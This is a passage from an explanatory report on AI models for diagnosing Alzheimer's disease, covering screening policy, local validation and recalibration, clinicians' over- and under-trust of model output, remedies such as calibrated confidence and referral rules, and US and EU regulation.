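Education is the largest gap in this evidence, and it matters most for combined models because schooling affects MMSE scores. Neither *A4-MR* nor the MCI study lists education among the groups it compared. Most of the 83 studies in the 2026 review of generalisation test a model across scanners and sites, and few look at differences between populations, such as education, language and income. A combined model trained on highly educated volunteers may treat an MMSE score of 23 as strong evidence of dementia in someone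 who left school at 12. Adding years of schooling as an input helps only if the training data include enough people who left school that early.

### Where screening policy stands

The USPSTF's 2020 statement concludes that the evidence is insufficient to weigh the benefits and harms of screening adults aged 65 and over who have no recognised symptoms, so it recommends neither for nor against screening. The Task Force found only one trial of screening itself, IU-CHOICE, which had 4,005 participants. Screening made no difference to quality of life, use of health care, depression or anxiety. But the trial was a weak test because 66% of those who screened positive refused further assessment, and 42% of the quality-of-life data were missing at 12 months.

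Refusals on that scale would undo much of a better model's advantage. If a model correctly flagged 45 of 50 ill people but 66% of those 45 refused an assessment, only about 15 would be diagnosed.

The Task Force is updating its 2020 statement on cognitive impairment, which remains in force. It published its *Final Research Plan* (USPSTF, 2025) in June 2025 but held no meeting on recommendations until November 2026. AcademyHealth (2026) reports in *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* that the draft recommendations at that meeting covered cervical cancer, alcohol use and perinatal depression. The grade matters commercially because most US insurers must cover services graded A or B at no cost to the patient.

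The UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC) took a firmer position in November 2025, when its members recommended against a population screening programme for dementia. They saw no accurate and reliable test and feared that screening would do more harm than good while treatment is so limited. UK NSC's *Evidence Map on Population Screening for Dementia* (2025) lists 45 new studies of screening tests but none of people whose MCI was found through a population screening programme. It also repeats a 2019 review's finding that most people under 85 who test positive do not have dementia, which matches the table above.

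Some respondents to the committee's consultation asked for targeted screening instead of screening the general population. The Down's Syndrome Association pointed out that adults with Down syndrome develop dementia much younger than others, and that the MMSE is unsuitable for people with a learning disability. Higher prevalence would make positive results more reliable in this group, but a combined model that relies on the MMSE could not be used for them. The committee invites proposals for targeted screening separately, because its review covered only the general population.

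The evidence map found 11 trials under way. Predictom, a European consortium, is also researching AI and early detection. Its *What If Your MRI Knows More Than Your Doctor Can See?*, published on 1 December 2026, describes a study that used blood-flow MRI in 418 people. The researchers extracted 2,970 features from 26 brain regions and trained a model to separate unimpaired people from those with MCI or dementia. The model was about 78% accurate, a figure that is hard to judge without the size of each group. Predictom acknowledges that the study does not show that the model can predict who will develop Alzheimer's or that using it improves patients' outcomes, and screening needs evidence of both.

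### Checking the model locally

A local check needs enough people with AD, and a large total number of patients doesn't guarantee that. To estimate a sensitivity of about 85% to within 5 percentage points, a clinic needs about 196 people with AD. That means testing about 650 patients if 30% have AD, or 3,900 if 5% do. With only 49 people with AD, the margin doubles to 10 points. With 100, the clinic can estimate the ratio of observed to predicted cases, a measure of calibration, to within about 20%.

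1. Write down the model version, the threshold, the scanners, the test versions and the rule for the true diagnosis before starting.
2. Run the model on consecutive patients without showing clinicians the output. Include people with blurred scans or unfinished tests, and count the cases that the model cannot process.
3. Have clinicians establish the diagnosis without the model's answer, and confirm a sample with amyloid tests. Assess some people with negative results too. In the screening example, 860 people test negative and 5 of them are ill, so a random sample of 200 would contain only about one missed case.
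4. Report the sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, along with the AUC, the calibration intercept and slope, and the Brier score. Run a model with the test scores alone on the same patients, to see whether the scan still helps. Break the results down by sex, ethnicity, schooling and scanner, with intervals.
5. Recalibrate on half of the patients and test the result on the other half. Start by adjusting only the intercept, and adjust the slope as well if the data clearly require it. A few hundred patients are too few to retrain the network.
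6. Set limits in advance for when the clinic will stop using the model, for example if the lower end of the interval for sensitivity falls below 75%.

Suppose the model predicts 60 cases among 400 patients and clinicians find 40. The average predicted risk is 15%, but 10% of patients have the disease, so the predicted odds need to be multiplied by about 0.63. A predicted risk of 70% then becomes about 60%. This correction is approximate because predicted risks vary between patients, so statistical software should fit the final intercept.

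The clinic has to repeat some of these checks whenever the equipment changes. An update to the software that measures brain regions is easiest to check, because staff can run old scans through both versions and compare the probabilities. A new scanner requires new images. If 30 volunteers have a scan on both machines, and the change in their log-odds has a standard deviation of 0.5, the clinic can estimate the average shift to within about 0.18, or about 4.5 percentage points at a probability of 50%.

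Cognitive tests need a different method, because people who take two versions in a row do better on the second through practice. Staff can instead assign the old or the new version at random for a few weeks. If scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, 100 patients on each version are enough to measure the difference to within about 0.8 points. Switching to another test is riskier. The Montreal Cognitive Assessment is also scored out of 30 but is harder than the MMSE, so entering its scores in the MMSE field will raise many patients' stated risk of dementia without any error message.

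## How clinicians use the output, and the risk of over-trust

Even after a clinic recalibrates a model on its own patients, doctors may misdiagnose them by following a wrong prediction or ignoring a correct one. Experiments have found both errors.

### Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one has better evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* separates it into two kinds of error. A commission error means following wrong advice despite contradictory information. For example, a doctor might diagnose AD because the model gives it a 90% probability, even though the patient's daughter has explained that the memory lapses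 began with a depression. An omission error means failing to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, a doctor might not order the amyloid test that the symptoms called for because the model puts the probability of AD at 10%.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss correct advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people doing a difficult decision task were right 37.0% of the time on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI system's answer. The researchers had told them that the system was right about 76% of the time, so copying its answer every time would probably have given a much better result. Each extra point of initial confidence lowered the odds of people switching to the system's answer when it conflicted with their own by about 42%.

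*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

### Why dementia diagnosis invites both mistakes

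Doctors learn when to trust a tool by finding out when it was wrong, which can take years in dementia. *Impact of a clinical decision support tool on prediction of progression* (Bruun, Frederiksen and colleagues, 2019) describes a 76-year-old woman with MCI who had a perfect MMSE score but remembered only 1 of 10 words after a delay. The software placed her at 0.51 on a scale from 0 (stable) to 1 (progressing). Her clinician had expected her to stay stable, but changed the prediction to AD dementia after seeing the output. The change looked like a mistake after two years, when she still had MCI, but a year later she had AD dementia.

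*AI-based differential diagnosis of dementia etiologies on multimodal data* (Xue, Kowshik and colleagues, 2024) describes a worldwide shortage of behavioural neurologists and neuropsychologists, and long waits for specialists even in cities. This shortage is a reason to build the tools, but it also means that a general practitioner often has no specialist to help check their output. People defer to a machine more as its answers become harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education.

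A percentage calculated from a brain scan looks like a measurement, but it depends on the diagnoses in the training data and often on an MMSE score. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of the 22 people interviewed worried about AI giving wrong answers with high confidence. A consultant surgeon feared that junior doctors would not feel able to question the AI.

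### Doctors diagnosing dementia with and without software

Bruun and colleagues ran the most informative study, because it took place in memory clinics and followed patients to check the clinicians' predictions. It included 429 patients at four European centres, 230 with memory complaints but no measurable decline and 199 with MCI. Eight clinicians predicted who would progress to a worse diagnosis, first from the usual information and then, typically four weeks later, with a program called PredictND. The program combined cognitive tests, MRI and, where available, spinal-fluid results into the 0-to-1 score, and showed how much each measurement contributed. After an average of 1.7 years, 84 patients had progressed.

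The program made almost no difference to accuracy. Clinicians changed 56 predictions after seeing it, 29 of them correctly and 27 wrongly. The results look different once the patients are split by how extreme the program's score was. The last row is calculated from the other two:

| Patients | Clinician alone | Clinician with program | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 429 | 76% | 77% | 79% |
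| 203 with scores up to 0.2 or from 0.8 | 90% | 93% | 96% |
| The other 226 | about 64% | about 63% | about 64% |

For the 203 patients with extreme scores, the program alone was right in about 13 more cases than the unaided clinicians. Clinicians who saw its output were right in only about six more, so they trusted the program too little where it was reliable. For the other patients, where it was not reliable, seeing the output led to about four more mistakes.

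Clinicians' confidence rose by 4 points on a 100-point scale, but greater confidence was a poor sign that a prediction was correct. They moved to a higher confidence category for 106 patients, and 78% of those predictions were correct, compared with 77% of all predictions. The program also made them more inclined to expect stability. They identified 60% of the patients who progressed, down from 67%, so they missed about six more. These are before-and-after comparisons, so some of the changes may come from looking at the case a second time.

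A second PredictND study, on diagnosing the cause of dementia, had a similar result. According to *Potential New Approaches for Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias*, 747 patients completed it, and clinicians changed 13% of diagnoses. Their accuracy did not change significantly, but their confidence rose.

Radiologists have also underused good measurements. Persson, Rhodius-Meester and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic MRI Volumetry Assisted Visual Assessment of the Medial Temporal Lobe*, had two experienced neuroradiologists grade shrinkage by eye in 366 patients from an Oslo memory clinic. For about half of the scans, each radiologist also had a report from NeuroQuant, a program that compares the size of a patient's hippocampus with that of healthy people of the same age and sex. The AUC for telling dementia from memory complaints without measurable decline was 0.76 by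 eye and 0.79 with the report, a difference that could be chance, while the program's measurement alone reached 0.85.

Persson and colleagues suspect that long experience made the radiologists less open to the software. The grading scale may also explain part of the gap. It has five grades for each side of the brain, so the average of the two sides can take only nine values and ranks patients less finely than a percentile. In patients over 65, the report significantly raised the AUC, from 0.68 to 0.79.

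Other studies are more favourable. In *Automated quantitative MRI volumetry reports support diagnostic interpretation in dementia*, nine raters judged 45 scans with and without a similar report. Their sensitivity for Alzheimer's was higher with the report, but only the consultants became significantly more accurate. In *Cerebra* (2026), six clinicians each assessed 20 cases with an AI dashboard and 20 others without it. They predicted risk better and were more confident with the dashboard. With 120 readings in each condition, however, a difference of less than about 12 percentage points could easily be chance.

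The largest gain comes from StateViewer, a Mayo Clinic program that interprets FDG-PET, a scan of the brain's sugar use. *How AI Could Help Doctors Diagnose the Right Dementia* (Spichak, 2026) reports that radiologists who used it were over three times likelier to be right. The figure is a ratio of odds, so a radiologist who was right 60% of the time would improve to about 83%. The radiologists only had to tell two uncommon types of dementia apart.

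Xue and colleagues asked 12 neurologists to rate 100 cases and reported that "AI-augmented" assessments had an AUC 26.25% higher than the neurologists' own. The augmented score was the arithmetic average of the neurologist's confidence and the model's probability. The neurologists never saw the model's output, so this widely quoted result does not show whether they would have used it well, ignored it or been misled by it. The same applies to the reported gain for seven neuroradiologists.

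### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

None of these dementia studies planted errors to see whether doctors would notice them. Researchers in other fields have done so and found large effects.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

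| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers gave the wrong rating more often than the right one when the suggestion was wrong.

A randomised study in JAMA tested how systematically biased AI models affected 457 hospital clinicians' judgements of written cases of acute respiratory failure. McKnight's Senior Living reports that each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with a biased model's. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the clinicians were right about 73% of the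 time without help. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points and the biased models lowered it by 11.3. If one in five of a hospital's models were this biased, the harm would roughly cancel the benefit of the other four.

Training doctors about AI did not prevent over-trust in a 2025 trial in Pakistan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group given sound recommendations averaged 84.9%. The group whose recommendations contained serious errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the two groups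 did equally well on the other three cases, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each case that contained them. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

An AI's real errors can do less damage than errors planted for a study. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), people reading X-rays gained 13.4 points when the AI was correct and lost 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the advice would help on balance if it were right more than about 26% of the time. Students lost 9.6 points when the advice was wrong, so it would have to be right more than about 42% of the time to help them on balance.

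### What carries over to a memory clinic

The size of these effects does not carry over to Alzheimer's diagnosis. The doctors were judging mammograms or written cases under time pressure, and they could not question a patient or phone a relative. A clinician who has just spent an hour with a patient has more reason to resist a wrong answer. Text from a chatbot may also persuade clinicians in a way that a percentage alone does not.

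The planted error rates of 30% to 50% are realistic for Alzheimer's models moved to a new dataset. In OASIS-3, 78% of the "AD" answers from NITROGEN, the model built for missing tests, were wrong. Clinicians can also come to trust a model that is right about typical patients, as they did after ten correct mammogram suggestions, and the model can then fail on less typical ones, such as an 85-year-old with LATE.

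Less experienced doctors are probably at the greatest risk of over-trust. Their accuracy fell most in the mammogram experiment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation of breast-imaging decisions with 20 trainees, found that more advanced training protected strongly against automation bias. For dementia, this suggests that general practitioners are most at risk, since they are least able to judge a model's quality, although they would also gain most from a good one. Memory specialists seem more likely to ignore useful advice, as the Oslo radiologists and the PredictND clinicians did.

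### Testing the proposed remedies

Doctors respond to the confidence an AI system displays. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 healthcare professionals were given breast cancer cases with AI advice. High confidence scores raised their trust but led them to over-rely on the system, which lowered their accuracy. Low scores made them slower and more cautious. Displaying a probability therefore helps only if it is calibrated, and an overconfident one may be worse than an answer with no probability.

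A separate warning signal can work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases using ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained serious errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The light came from ratings by three other language models, so it could turn red when ChatGPT was confidently wrong. A light based on an Alzheimer's model's own confidence could not do this. After NITROGEN withheld its uncertain answers, 76 of its 122 errors remained, and such a light would have shown green for all of them.

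In the JAMA study, half of the clinicians saw heat maps of the areas that had influenced the model. Clinicians gained 4.4 points from the standard model with these maps, compared with 2.9 without them. But the maps did not protect clinicians from the errors of biased models, even when they highlighted something irrelevant, such as bone density. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that explanations raised confidence without improving accuracy. In Alzheimer's models the maps are also unstable, so doctors are even less likely to spot an error from them.

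The format of an explanation may affect how much it helps clinicians. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a radiography study by Prinster and colleagues in which explanations that pointed to features of the patient's own image improved accuracy more than comparisons with typical examples. The explanations influenced the radiologists largely without their noticing. For a combined model, a list of the inputs that raised or lowered the probability would at least let a doctor see that a low MMSE score accounted for most of it, and consider that the patient left school at 12, which may have lowered the score.

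Recording the clinician's judgement before showing the AI's output preserves an independent opinion and makes every change visible. The sleep-scoring paper cites a 2021 study in which people often accepted wrong suggestions unless the software forced them to think the case through. But recording an opinion first does not remove automation bias. The X-ray readers had all given their own answers before they saw the AI's, and the students still lost 9.6 points to wrong advice. Recording an opinion could also make doctors cling to it, since confident people are the most likely to reject a conflicting answer. The PredictND clinicians recorded their opinions first and captured only half of the available benefit. No dementia study has compared this order with showing the AI's output first.

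**Abstention.** The PredictND results make a fair case for withholding uncertain answers. The program's middle-range scores did not help clinicians, so they would have lost nothing if it had answered only for the 203 patients with extreme scores. But more than half of the patients would then have received no answer, and about seven of the 13 missed opportunities in the confident group would remain unless clinicians also learned to trust the program's confident answers. *AI's new prescription* (Shryock, 2026) describes a more active version from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, software that checks whether a model's confidence exceeds the evidence and, if so, recommends a specific test or a specialist. The team is introducing it to clinicians in the Boston area but has not yet reported whether it improves their decisions.

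### One patient with a stated risk of 95%

Suppose Helen, aged 78, comes to a clinic with memory problems that are getting worse. A combined model gives her a 95% probability that Alzheimer's disease is the cause, but only 70% of the patients who receive this score at her clinic have the disease. The clinic diagnoses Alzheimer's and plans treatment when the probability is above 80%.

An error of this size is easy to make. A model trained on equal numbers of people with and without the disease, and perfectly calibrated on that mix, would report 95% when the true probability was 70% at a clinic where 11% of patients have the disease. Training on clinical diagnoses can also make a model overconfident. In the Oslo study, doctors had amyloid results for 170 patients with a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's, and only 100 (59%) were positive. Doubtful cases were probably over-represented, because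 these patients were tested when their doctors saw a need. Still, a model could predict such diagnoses perfectly and be far too confident that patients have the disease.

If the clinic orders an amyloid PET scan, the error does limited damage. In the autopsy study cited by Jack and colleagues, PET detected 96% of people with substantial plaques and gave no false positives. Some people with amyloid have symptoms from another cause, however, so the table assumes that 10% of patients without Alzheimer's as the cause also test positive. It shows 100 patients with Helen's score:

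| | Alzheimer's is the cause | Another cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET positive | 67 | 3 | 70 |
| PET negative | 3 | 27 | 30 |

If Helen's scan is positive, the probability of Alzheimer's is 96%. If it is negative, the probability falls to 9%, and the doctor should look for another cause. But over-trust can persist even after a good confirmatory test. A doctor who still believes the model's 95% starts from odds of 19 to 1, so a negative scan lowers their estimate only to 46%. The doctor might then dismiss the scan as a false negative and keep the diagnosis, although it is wrong for nine in ten such patients.

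Doctors give amyloid PET scans a lot of weight. *Clinical Effect of Early vs Late Amyloid Positron Emission Tomography*, a randomised trial, found that after three months doctors were at least 90% confident in their diagnosis for 40% of patients who had an early scan, compared with 11% of those who had to wait for one. These figures measure doctors' confidence, not whether the diagnoses were right.

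The clinic diagnoses all 100 patients without a scan because 95% is above its threshold, but 30 of them have something else. An 80% threshold means the clinic accepts one wrong diagnosis for every four right ones, so it counts a wrong diagnosis as four times as harmful as a right one is useful. If 95 diagnoses were right and 5 wrong, the balance of benefit and harm would be 95 − (4 × 5) = 75. With 70 right and 30 wrong, it is 70 − (4 × 30) = −50, which is worse than diagnosing nobody. If the model had given a calibrated probability of 70%, the clinic would have kept investigating.

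### The harms of a wrong result

A false positive can stop clinicians from looking for the real cause of a patient's memory problems. Depression, thyroid disease and normal pressure hydrocephalus (a build-up of fluid in the brain) can impair memory and are treatable. Xue and colleagues note that misdiagnosis leads to inappropriate medication and worse health. The patient may also give up driving or work unnecessarily.

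The amyloid-removing drugs can cause swelling or small bleeds in the brain, known as amyloid-related imaging abnormalities. The amyloid test that doctors must order before prescribing them protects patients who have no amyloid, but not the three people in the table who have amyloid and whose symptoms come from something else. Xue and colleagues point out that the risk of these abnormalities is higher if the symptoms come from blood vessel disease.

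A false negative delays planning and treatment, which matters because the drugs are for the early stages. It can also falsely reassure. Among the MCI patients whom the PredictND clinicians judged stable with the program's help, 22% progressed within about a year and a half. The 223 patients whom Kun Zhao's MRI models missed had relatively good MMSE scores, which can add to the false reassurance. A doctor should therefore book a follow-up visit for anyone whose symptoms worry the family, whatever the model's result.

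### A referral rule based on disagreement

A clinic could run an MRI-only and a tests-only model alongside the combined one and use the gap between them to decide who needs a specialist. Both must first be calibrated on local patients. A possible rule is:

1. If one model gives more than 70% and the other less than 30%, refer the patient for specialist assessment or an amyloid test, whatever the combined probability.
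2. If both give more than 70%, continue towards a diagnosis of Alzheimer's, but confirm amyloid before prescribing a drug that removes it. Over the age of 80, confirm it before making the diagnosis, because LATE can mislead both models.
3. If both give less than 30%, refer anyway when the patient is getting worse or a relative describes a clear change.
4. In all other cases, or if a scan or test is missing or unreliable, treat the result as unresolved and repeat or extend the testing.

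The invented clinic used earlier to explain double counting gives an idea of the workload. Of its 1,000 patients, 200 have the disease, and here a normal or abnormal result stands in for a low or high probability:

| Scan and test | Patients | With the disease | Share with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both abnormal | 140 | 100 | 71% |
| Only one abnormal | 240 | 80 | 33% |
| Both normal | 620 | 20 | 3% |

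Referring everyone whose results disagree means that 240 people get further assessment, 80 of whom are ill. Among the rest, there are 60 errors: 40 false alarms and 20 missed cases. Relying on the test alone would produce 160 errors.

The same table shows the rule's main weakness. A well-calibrated combined model would give all 240 people a probability of about 33%, so a clinic could pick the same patients by referring everyone with a middling probability. Disagreement helps only when the combined model is miscalibrated or nearly ignores one source, as the networks of Brima and colleagues seem to have done with the scan. It could then expose errors that are not visible in the combined probability.

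No study has tested this rule. The closest precedent is *Computerized decision support to optimally funnel patients through the diagnostic pathway* (2024), which used the same kind of score as PredictND to choose each patient's next test. Cognitive testing alone distinguished people with dementia from controls with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 75%, and 77% of the patients went on to have an MRI scan. However, patients had further tests when their results were uncertain, not when they conflicted, and the study included only controls and people with established dementia.

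A trial of the disagreement rule would have to compare it with referral on the combined probability alone, at the same number of referrals. It would need to use amyloid tests and later diagnoses to count the errors each method catches, and record whether doctors follow the rule. The 70% and 30% limits are only starting points.

### What guidelines and regulators require

Reporting guidelines list what researchers should publish. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of prediction models, includes both calibration and discrimination, which is how well a model separates the groups. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, is for the first small studies of decision support in real clinics and covers how users interacted with the system, how often they followed it and what errors occurred. CONSORT-AI, for randomised trials, covers how the AI's output contributed to decisions. None of them sets a minimum level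 of performance, so a study can comply fully while reporting a badly calibrated model.

US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so a combined model that reads MRI scans is a medical device and needs FDA authorisation. FDA guidance recommends making a model's logic clear enough for clinicians to review, although the JAMA study shows that such explanations may do little to protect them. A 2025 draft guidance recommends testing across patient groups and a plan for monitoring performance after release. Guidance does not bind developers, but the FDA can attach binding conditions to a particular product, as it did when it required a follow-up study of BrainSee. It sets no general limit on calibration error.

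The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats AI in most diagnostic devices as high-risk. Article 14 addresses over-trust directly by requiring developers to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Developers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions and monitor it after sale, and hospitals must assign trained staff to oversee it. The Act does not require calibrated probabilities. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start in August 2027, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. For now, the EU's medical device rules apply, which require clinical evidence and surveillance after sale but do not mention automation bias.
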